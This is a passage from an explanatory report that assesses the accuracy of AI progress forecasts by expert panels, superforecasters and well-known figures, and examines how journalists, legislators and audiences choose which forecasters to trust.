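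The experts' median forecasts look too low by the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 update, the best systems managed tasks that take people about a working week, and this length was doubling every 3.6 months. These figures probably refer to the usual 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is shorter. If the 80% horizon doubled at the same pace from May, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of December, roughly four times the experts' median. In October, Todd thought that his own forecast of 6 hours, roughly twice the median, was on track.

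Simply extrapolating the earlier trend would again have been more accurate than the panel. Before the November update, task lengths had been doubling roughly every four months. Starting from 1.5 hours in late April, that pace gives about 6.4 hours by the end of December. The experts predicted 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, a marked slowdown.

They had some grounds for caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easy stretch could overstate later progress, but progress did not slow after AI passed that stretch.

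The final result will also depend on what METR manages to measure. It doesn't test every model, and in May it warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. METR's tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that software can check, so even a perfect forecast of the horizon would be a limited guide to AI's effect on employment.

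The published comparisons on these questions treat the experts as a single group. Separate scores for computer scientists, company staff, economists and policy researchers would be more useful here, but the groups made similar forecasts, so any differences between their medians are likely to be small compared with the error they shared.

### What members changed their minds about

The panel's view of AI's importance changed only slightly over nine months of fast progress. In the first and eighth waves, members predicted AI's impact on society by 2040 using a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 on the scale is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium such as agriculture.

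| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the same people's answers in both waves, so the changes do not come from pessimists leaving the panel. Superforecasters changed their answers about twice as much as experts did and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. They may have had more to correct, or may be more willing to change their minds. Four months of argument in the persuasion tournament had hardly changed either side's views, so seeing results seems to have changed people's minds more than debate did.

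About 74% of panelists stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. The small average change may be reasonable. Someone who already expected AI to matter as much as electricity by 2040 can be surprised by a mathematics score without learning much about how quickly hospitals and schools will change.

### Questions that the panel itself will settle

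Some of the panel's most quoted forecasts are about its members' future opinions. In the first wave, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and predicted what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that each one best matched reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, rather than as a predicted share of the panel.

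Two members can both answer 30% for "rapid" while holding different beliefs. One may be sure that exactly 30% of her colleagues will choose it, which makes a majority impossible. Another may see a 30% chance that everyone will choose it and a 70% chance that nobody will, which gives a majority a 30% chance. Critics pointed this out soon after publication, and the institute changed its wording to describe the expected share of votes.

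The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids that confusion. Respondents estimated the probability that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of majority agreement by then. If the panel does reach a majority, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

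The experts' forecasts imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057. The 2050 date is earlier because it assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which is midway between the two. The 2057 date is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

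Resolving questions by a vote of a few hundred informed people with a written definition is better than relying on one philosopher to judge AGI, as the 2022 tournament did. But some of the voters will be deciding whether their own forecasts were right. The panel's membership will also change. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. The panel has funding for only a few years, so it may not exist in 2050, let alone 2099.

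Resolving questions by vote may also make the categories look more alike than they are. An economist who doubts that AGI is possible and an engineer who expects it in three years are both predicting how the same colleagues will vote, so their answers can be close even when their views of AI are very different. Questions that resolve on outside data, such as benchmark scores and working hours, avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that workplace makes little difference.

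## The public record of well-known figures

The heads of AI companies did not answer the expert panel's questions, so anyone judging their accuracy has to rely on interviews, speeches and essays. These statements are weak evidence because they are usually vague, they rarely include a probability, and people remember them selectively. Optimists also make more visible mistakes when progress is slow, because their deadlines pass, and sceptics make more when it is fast.

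Choosing cases by a fixed rule helps a little. The main statements compared here have a known date, drew attention before anyone knew the outcome, and made a claim that events could contradict. They come from both optimists and sceptics. They still can't be used to calculate anyone's success rate, because nobody has collected all of these people's predictions.

### How AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem

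In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had so far solved only one of them. He expected the solution to take "a year or year and a half", according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the expert panel's report on its second survey. The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds.

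In June 2025 Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven for *What's next for AI and math* that "we're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A month later, after AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked in a post whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Litt pointed out that olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years, but he added that some or all of the obstacles might soon disappear.

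Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the panel estimated how likely AI was to solve one of the problems or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Answers were similar across the panel's groups but varied among individuals. The most confident quarter of experts gave at least 50% by 2030, while the least confident quarter gave 10% or less.

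Experts who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis. They also argued that mathematics suits AI because software can check a proof. Most of those who gave low probabilities either didn't mention him or dismissed company announcements in general, and one cited Bridson instead. Many of them thought AI could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts these problems seemed to need.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel's research, explains why he answered 2%, 40% and 80%. He answered 2% because a problem would count as solved only once Clay recognised the solution, and Clay waits at least two years after publication. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027.

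For the later dates, Mayland's forecast depended most on how far he trusted Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. He described the task as judging whether Hassabis "is a serious person or not". His 40% forecast for 2030 was about twice the median of the other superforecasters, and he was surprised they had not given the DeepMind statement more weight.

DeepMind made progress but did not reach its goal. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) and academic partners including Tristan Buckmaster and Javier Gómez-Serrano announced new singularities, places where a solution becomes infinite, in fluid equations simpler than Navier-Stokes. They found them using neural networks with the laws of physics built in. By March 2026, traders on Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* gave the team a 13% chance of publishing a full solution by the end of the year. On 26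 August 2026, Brown University's *From the Lab* (2026) reported that Gómez-Serrano did not expect definitive answers quickly. If the networks found a candidate solution, proving it correct could take years.

OpenAI announced its solution thirteen days later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that after the company's agents found the proof, another AI model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. The proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without computers and that was radically different from the usual approach. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster had taken up the same strategy about a year earlier, this time with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and that company's language models.

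The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, sixteen months after Litt's remark. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude, and that he and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's that same day.

### Insiders, institutions and fine print

Hassabis was right that AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize Problem, and the solution came only about two months after the latest date he gave. But he was wrong about which company would do it, even though he knew most about his own company's work. His private information was about DeepMind's neural networks, and a different kind of AI solved the problem first, using a different mathematical strategy. He may have judged the general pace of AI well, or he may have been lucky.

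A strict grader would mark Hassabis's forecast as a miss because DeepMind did not deliver, but a policymaker who believed him would have been better prepared for 2026 than one who believed Bridson.

Inside knowledge was more useful in the final weeks. By 22 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down. Brown University's article appeared four days later and did not mention it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI had meanwhile heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and that on 1 September it set its new model to work on the rest. The rumours were exaggerated, but people who had heard them knew more than almost any public forecaster. This fits the expectation that insiders have the greatest advantage just before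 an event and a smaller one when forecasting further ahead.

Bridson's job made him an authority on what counts as a solution, and as a mathematician he knew how hard the problems were, but neither qualified him to predict how fast AI would improve. Unlike Hassabis, he had no AI products to sell, so his case also shows that an expert without a commercial interest can be badly wrong. However, he gave no date, and he may have meant only the systems of mid-2025.

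Litt has a better defence, because whether a proof is *clearly* on the horizon depends on the evidence at the time. He also changed his mind quickly. After AI models solved more than half of the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge in February 2026, he wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

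AI solved Navier–Stokes in 2026, but the panel's question about 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no" because its fine print requires Clay's two-year wait, which can't end before September 2028. The table shows the Brier scores the forecasts would receive if it does.

| Outcome under Clay's rules | Mayland | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| No recognised AI solution by the end of 2027 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
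| Recognised solution by the end of 2030 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| No recognised solution by the end of 2030 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Mayland will probably be right about 2027, but that will show only that he read the rules carefully. His 40% forecast for 2030 is better evidence of his view of AI. A solution had to appear by the end of 2028 to count by 2030, so he must have given AI at least a 40% chance of finding one within about three years.

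Whether he also wins on 2030 depends on how quickly Clay awards the prizes. Clay took more than seven years to award the prize for the only problem solved earlier, and a similar delay would push recognition of Navier–Stokes past 2030. The Riemann proof could take even longer because it consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper. Independent mathematicians confirmed within a day that the steps were valid, but Clay says that formal verification alone is not enough, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must gain broad acceptance. The experts who doubted AI most could therefore end up with the best scores for 2030, even though AI solved two of the problems within fifteen months of the survey.

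### Pioneers, company heads and sceptics

Other well-known forecasts have shorter histories, but most of their outcomes are clearer.

| Forecaster and position at the time | Statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, professor, with Allen Newell of RAND (1957) | "Within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon (1965) | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work a man can do" | False in 1985 |
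| Marvin Minsky, professor (1967) | Within a generation, the problem of creating AI "will substantially be solved" | False in the 1990s |
| Geoffrey Hinton, professor and Google researcher (2016) | "People should stop training radiologists now", because AI will do better within five years, or perhaps ten | Demand for radiologists was still growing in 2025 |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla (April 2019) | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" next year | Tesla began a small service in one city in June 2025 |
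| Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist (January 2022) | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text won't learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | Language models could answer such questions by 2023 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (March 2025) | AI will be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months | Roughly true within Anthropic, false for the industry |

Simon and Minsky were among the leading AI researchers of their time. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found similar overconfidence in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. Minsky and the other organisers expected ten people to make significant progress on several basic problems in one summer. They had excellent credentials and some early successes, but were far too optimistic. Armstrong and colleagues concluded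 from five case studies that experts' judgement of AI timelines is generally poor, and that forecasts based on explicit models do better.

One of the five cases was a sceptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in a 1965 paper for RAND that AI was about to run into serious difficulties. He had never built an AI system, yet for the next two decades his view held up much better than Simon's. Critics mocked him after a chess program beat him in 1967, because they remembered him as saying that computers would never play decent chess. Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs of the time. Litt's remark about the Riemann hypothesis could easily be misremembered in the same way.

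Hinton combined a forecast about image analysis with advice about a profession. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also choose examinations, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. In 2025, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Forecasters made similar mistakes about the trials with novices and programmers.

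Musk's robotaxi forecast was about his own company, so lack of information can hardly explain the error. He has also repeatedly postponed a broader forecast. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. If it does, people may remember only the last forecast.

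Whether Amodei's forecast was right depends on what "the code" means. In October 2025, a month after his deadline, he said that the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. That same month Google, one of the heaviest users of AI for programming, put its own share at nearly half, so the forecast was clearly wrong about the software industry as a whole. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) that Anthropic had given the figure in a securities filing. A company has stronger legal reasons to be careful in a filing than its head has at a conference. But the filing doesn't show when the share first passed 90%, so it can't confirm that the forecast came true on time even at Anthropic.

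He also predicted that AI might write essentially all code within twelve months, by March 2026. This prediction can't be scored because he said "might". The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of programmers' work it has taken over, because people still decide what to build and review the results.

LeCun's example failed unusually quickly, though he could reply that a model can give the right answer without understanding how objects move. His interview may also have slightly spoiled the test, since its transcript explained the fact he thought no text contained. In January 2025 he made a broader forecast, predicting that something better would replace the current type of language model as the core of AI systems within three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030.

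The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is best known for *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay that *Nautilus* published in March 2022. He opened it with Hinton's remark about radiologists, then gave examples of dangerous and false answers from OpenAI's GPT-3. Progress since then makes the title look badly wrong. Marcus replies that he meant reliability, and AI models do still make things up. The essay contains no deadline or measure for testing either reading, so it can't count for or against his accuracy.

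Marcus made a much clearer forecast a few months later, when he offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five things he thought AI would be unable to do in 2029. They included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Marcus would lose if AI managed three of the five. Musk did not take the bet. The translation of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours suggests that Marcus may be wrong about mathematics, though a single proof does not show that AI can translate any proof it is given. He seems more likely to be right about cooking, because robots have often progressed more slowly than forecasters expected.

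### Kurzweil and Kokotajlo

Selective memory is less of a problem with long lists of predictions than with single quotations, because graders can check every item. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made well over a hundred predictions for 2009. He later graded them himself and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers who graded them for Armstrong and colleagues rated about 42% as true or weakly true. Armstrong organised a similar exercise for the book's predictions for 2019, and graders rated only about a quarter as true or weakly true and more than half as plainly false.

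Much of the gap between Kurzweil's own grade and the volunteers' comes from vague wording. If the prediction is that people will commonly do something by 2009, a generous grader will accept a few early adopters, while a strict one will require it in most homes. The drop in accuracy from the 2009 predictions to the 2019 ones is more informative, since volunteers graded both sets. It fits the audits of older technology forecasts, in which accuracy fell as the time horizon grew.

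Kurzweil's most famous forecast, which he has made since 1999, is that AI will reach human level by 2029. For most of that time, most AI researchers thought this was far too early, but several company heads now expect a similar date. He could turn out to be nearly right about the most important question after being wrong about most of the smaller ones. That would be some evidence for his method of extrapolating the growth of computing power, but it would be only one success.

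Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known forecaster to build a reputation largely outside universities and companies. In August 2021, while working at a small research organisation, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. He correctly predicted that chatbots would become popular, that developers would have models reason step by step, and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips. But he expected AI propaganda to transform politics sooner than it seems to have.

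*What 2026 Looks Like* does not meet the rule for choosing cases, because few people outside the field had heard of it until its accurate predictions made it famous. It is still impressive because it correctly predicted several specific, unrelated details, which is much harder to do by luck than getting one bold prediction right. But it is better evidence about Kokotajlo than about independent forecasters in general.

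His next scenario, *AI 2027*, was famous from the start. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, then founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. He published the scenario in April 2025 with four co-authors, including Alexander, who had graded the surveys of AI researchers. In it, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and far surpasses people in general by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors described 2027 as a plausible date rather than a firm prediction, and his own median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

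In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that an AI system would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but none had reached that score by the end of the year. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

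At a steady 65% of the predicted pace, the superhuman programmer that the scenario places 23 months after its publication would take about 35 months (23 / 0.65), arriving in about March 2028 instead of March 2027. But in the scenario AI speeds up AI research, so most of the dramatic predictions come after 2025, and progress close to schedule in the first year is little evidence for the rest. Forecasters who grade themselves also choose which predictions to count, although Kokotajlo and Lifland did report that progress had been slower than they predicted.

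The *AI 2027* team therefore erred in the opposite direction from the panel's experts. But the panel gave medians, while the team described one possible future in detail. Comparing them fairly would require the team's probabilities for the same questions.

### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Company heads need investors, customers and staff, and predictions of rapid progress help to attract all three, so some people distrust their forecasts. Musk's robotaxi forecast shows how far off such predictions can be. But as defenders usually reply, a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. A short calculation shows how to take both points into account.

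Suppose that before hearing from a company head, a listener gives some breakthrough a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date. If the breakthrough really is coming, the company head will announce it with a probability of 80%. If it isn't, he will announce it anyway with a probability of 40%, because the announcement is good for business. After hearing the announcement, the listener should believe

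0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 18%.

If the speaker has equally good information but no motive to exaggerate, so that he makes a false announcement only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives about 64%. Commercial interest therefore removes most of the announcement's value as evidence, but the listener's estimate should still rise above 10%. If the company head would make the announcement whatever he knew, the probability would stay at 10%. It should fall only if he is more likely to make the announcement when it is false than when it is true.

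Mayland's forecast can be read in the same way. If his trust in Hassabis explained the whole gap between his 40% for 2030 and the other superforecasters' 20.5%, he judged Hassabis about 2.6 times as likely to make the statement if a solution was coming as if it wasn't. That would be moderate trust, more than the 2 to 1 for the company head in the example and far less than the 16 to 1 for the disinterested speaker. He had some reason to trust Hassabis, whom Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, described that same month as measured about AGI and quick to criticise people who hype AI for business reasons.

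Forecasters with a commercial interest aren't always too optimistic. Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim founded Harmonic, which builds AI for mathematics, so bold forecasts in this area are good publicity for them. *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, a note based on an interview with them, gives 2029 as the possible date for resolving the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians working with AI beat the first date by about two years and the second by about three.

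Commercial interest can also make a forecast come true. OpenAI heard that a rival's models had made a breakthrough, and spent several million dollars on computing power to see whether its own model could match it. Without that rivalry, the Navier–Stokes problem might have stayed unsolved for much longer than two months after Hassabis's deadline. Anthropic could raise the share of code that Claude writes by telling its engineers to use Claude more. Company heads should therefore be better at forecasting what their own staff will do with tools they control than what customers, regulators or rivals will do. Amodei's forecast fits that pattern, but Musk's and Hassabis's do not, because their companies failed to deliver what they had predicted.

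Sceptics have interests too. Marcus has built much of his public career on criticising current AI, through books, talks and a newsletter. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company developing an alternative to language models, so he now benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. But he held that view for years before he had a company, so money is unlikely to explain it. The same reasoning applies to Hassabis and Amodei, who both expected powerful AI long before they ran large companies.

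Inside knowledge doesn't lead to agreement either. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis, Amodei and LeCun disagreed in public about how close human-level AI was (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Amodei expected it much sooner than Hassabis did, although both ran leading AI companies, could see their own unreleased systems and stood to gain from enthusiasm about AI. If access or financial interest determined forecasts, theirs should have been similar.

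Forecasts that go against the speaker's interest are easier to interpret. In January 2025 Hassabis said that no company would reach AGI that year, while Musk was forecasting AI smarter than any human by the end of the year. Both headed AI companies and had similar reasons to sound optimistic. Hassabis was right, but his forecast attracted far less attention than his claim about the Millennium Prize.

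## How people become leading voices in technology policy

Journalists, committee chairs and ministers decide which forecasters everyone else hears. They seldom have predictions that have been scored for accuracy, so they choose people for other reasons, such as their job title or skill at explaining things. Several researchers have counted whom they choose, and psychologists have tested whom audiences believe. In the experiments, people care about past accuracy when they can see it, but newspaper readers and legislators usually can't.

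### Whom journalists quote

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), the best-known count of sources in AI news, examined eight months of coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about a company's product, initiative or announcement, and 33% of the distinct sources came from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Academics made up about 17%.

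Those figures look less lopsided beside the figures for technology news in general. *Explaining Mixtures of Sources in News Articles* (2024) sorted newspaper sources by affiliation and section. On the technology pages, 41% were corporate, 17% came from government and 9% were academic. On the science pages, 40% were academic and 10% corporate. British AI stories therefore quoted academics more often than technology stories in general, though the two studies used different papers and categories. Companies may owe much of their prominence to editors who treat AI as a business story rather than a scientific one.

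Later studies differ on how far companies dominate. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) looked at *The New York Times* from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Civil-society organisations supplied 3.5% of the people mentioned. Barakat doesn't say how many articles the sample contained, and some were about companies' own affairs, such as a lawsuit brought by X, where quotes from company staff would be expected.

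In Germany, by contrast, Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) found in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* that the press quoted scientists and businesspeople almost equally often. The counts are in their preprint, *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, which covers 905 articles about text-generating AI from ten German newspapers and magazines, published between November 2022 and April 2024. Software identified every personal name in the articles, and a coder then classified the people quoted on the subject. Businesspeople accounted for 30% of the 1,247 appearances by quoted people, scientists for 30% and people in politics for 12%.

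Lüders and colleagues also cite an American study by Chuan and colleagues (2019) of 399 newspaper articles. Its percentages look high because they are shares of articles rather than of people, and one article can quote several kinds of source.

| Coverage | What the percentages count | Business | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six British outlets (Brennen and colleagues) | Distinct sources | 33% | 17% |
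| American newspapers (Chuan and colleagues) | Articles with such a source | 65% | 29% |
| *The New York Times*, early 2024 (Barakat) | People quoted | 67% | Part of the other 33% |
| Ten German titles, 2022–24 (Lüders and colleagues) | Appearances by quoted people | 30% | 30% |

Readers can get less independent technical knowledge even when the number of scientists is equal. Lüders and colleagues judged that 730 of the German appearances involved real expertise on language models. People who build AI accounted for 41% of these, and people who assess its ethical and social consequences for 25%. Only 20% came from people who study how the technology works, the group best placed to check a company's claim about what its next model will do. The split is approximate because two coders did not always agree on the categories.

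The choice of sources also affects an article's tone. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, found that their AI coverage was generally cautious, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Including an outside source therefore seems to make a story more restrained, although reporters may also look harder for outside sources when they already have doubts.

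None of these studies recorded whether a source's earlier predictions had come true, so they can't directly show whether reporters reward accuracy. Reporters can pay uneven attention to sources' records, as in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, which reported the first results of the standing expert panel. The article was meant to correct the impression that company heads give, but it opened with forecasts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman and quoted the panel's members anonymously. It mentioned that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress towards an Olympiad gold medal, but didn't mention any of the company heads' earlier forecasts, such as Musk's million robotaxis.

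### Famous academics

Academics are a useful group for studying what makes someone famous, because citations measure how much other researchers use their work. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* looked at the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States, and counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned each of them up to September 2019. It found no statistically significant relationship between citations and news mentions.

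Ties to industry mattered far more. The 49 academics with such ties, 16% of the sample, received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the citations. Per person, they received about nine times as many mentions as the other academics. In the institute's statistical model, which adjusted for citations, field, gender and career length, the ratio was about 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States, though both estimates were very uncertain.

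Companies have large press offices, which may explain part of the gap. But they also hire academics who are already prominent, so fame may lead to the company job rather than result from it. Counting mentions alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The ten most-mentioned academics accounted for 77% of news mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of the sample had never appeared in the news. Journalists told the institute that they go back to people who answer quickly and speak well, and some admitted taking quotations from other outlets' stories. One said broadcasters who find somebody with "a plausible manner" tend to stick with that person for too long.

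When journalists prefer to quote people who have been quoted before, one person can become famous while an equally good colleague stays unknown. Suppose newspapers have quoted two academics once each, and each new article quotes one of them with a probability equal to her share of past quotations. In the long run, every possible split between the two is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one of them ends up with more than 80% of the quotations. If one lucky prediction gives the first academic two extra quotations at the start, she has an 87.5% chance of ending up ahead, even if she never makes another good forecast. Real journalists aren't this mechanical, but the example shows how a single success can keep bringing someone quotations long after it has stopped being informative.

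The German coverage was less concentrated. Only 17% of the people quoted appeared in more than one article, and Musk and Altman together accounted for about 5% of all appearances. That study covered only 17 months and included many kinds of speaker, such as novelists and teachers, while the Reuters Institute study covered decades and only academics. Both results could be right if the press quotes many different people about their experience of AI but relies on a small group as authorities on it.

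### Witnesses and advisers

Legislators rely on many of the same people. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and describes the participants as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry. Leach analysed the themes of the testimony, and a count of witnesses depends on who is classed as an industry representative. At the first three hearings, in 2023, five of the nine witnesses came from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. The other four were the academics Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor. In September 2024 the subcommittee heard four witnesses who had all once worked for a large technology company or sat on OpenAI's board, but they came to criticise the industry, so classing them as its representatives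 would misrepresent their views.

Other committees have heard from a different mix of witnesses. The witness list for the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), a hearing on the future of AI, includes only the president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, and researchers from two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and Brookings. None of the three worked at a university or at a company developing the most advanced models. The Brookings researcher, Nicol Turner Lee, is listed as the "minority witness", which means the party out of power chose her. Parties have a reason to invite people who will support their case, which gives a clear and sympathetic speaker an advantage over an accurate one. According to Rep. Min's office, the guests at a later, more informal House roundtable on AI and American power were executives of AI firms, academics and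 people introducing AI at large companies.

Official advisory bodies often give people seats because of the posts they hold. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to a board on AI safety and security. Thirteen were heads of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, as well as Delta Air Lines and the oil company Occidental Petroleum. Four led non-profit or civil-rights organisations and three held public office. The other two were Turner Lee and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. The board was set up to advise on AI in essential services such as power and transport, so it made sense to include an airline. But the company heads would have qualified regardless of their forecasting records.

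Scientific panels use different criteria. Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, is among the most-cited computer scientists in the world, and governments nominated experts to advise his team. Citations indicate knowledge better than a position at a company does, but the evidence that they indicate forecasting accuracy is no stronger. In the surveys of AI researchers, citation counts were not clearly related to what people forecast, and nobody has published scores that would show whether highly cited researchers forecast more accurately.

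### Why audiences believe confident speakers

Once a forecaster has an audience, confidence helps. Price and Stone (2004) showed participants two fictional financial advisers' estimates of the probability that various stocks would rise, along with what the stocks did. One adviser gave moderate probabilities and the other gave more extreme ones. Participants tended to prefer the more extreme adviser, even though that adviser was overconfident. Price and Stone called this tendency to take confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic.

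That preference can lead people to choose advisers whose probabilities are less accurate. If two advisers are each right about seven stocks in ten, the one who always claims 90% confidence earns a worse Brier score than the one who always claims 70%, even though both know the same amount about stocks.

Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge is reasonable when people are honest and know their own limits, because the confident ones are then better informed. It fails when someone is confident without good reason, and the listener cannot tell.

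Listeners can lose trust in a confident speaker once they notice that the confidence was misplaced. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had participants act as jurors and read testimony from witnesses who were either confident or unsure about a detail. When the detail turned out to be wrong, the confident witness lost more credibility than the unsure one, and could end up less credible overall. The participants seem to have considered whether the witness's confidence was a reliable sign of accuracy.

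That is a sensible way to reason. Suppose a forecaster says she is 90% sure, and a listener thinks it equally likely that she is well calibrated, and so right 90% of the time, or overconfident and right only 60% of the time. After one mistake, the chance that she is well calibrated falls from 50% to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 20%.

A forecaster who says she is 60% sure may be well calibrated, or she may be guessing and right half the time. If the two are equally likely at first, one mistake lowers the chance that she is well calibrated only from 50% to 44%, because even a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong 40% of the time when she is 60% sure.

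Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when participants received feedback on accuracy. When feedback was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying performance data on advisers who sounded confident.

Commentators can also avoid blame for wrong predictions by keeping their claims vague. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) compared people who stated their confidence in words with people who showed it through manner and posture. Both groups impressed observers at first. After poor results, observers turned against those who had stated their confidence, but still rated those who had only looked confident above cautious people. A confident manner kept its benefit because it was easier to deny than a definite claim. A commentator who speaks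 with great assurance about what AI "could" do is protected in much the same way.

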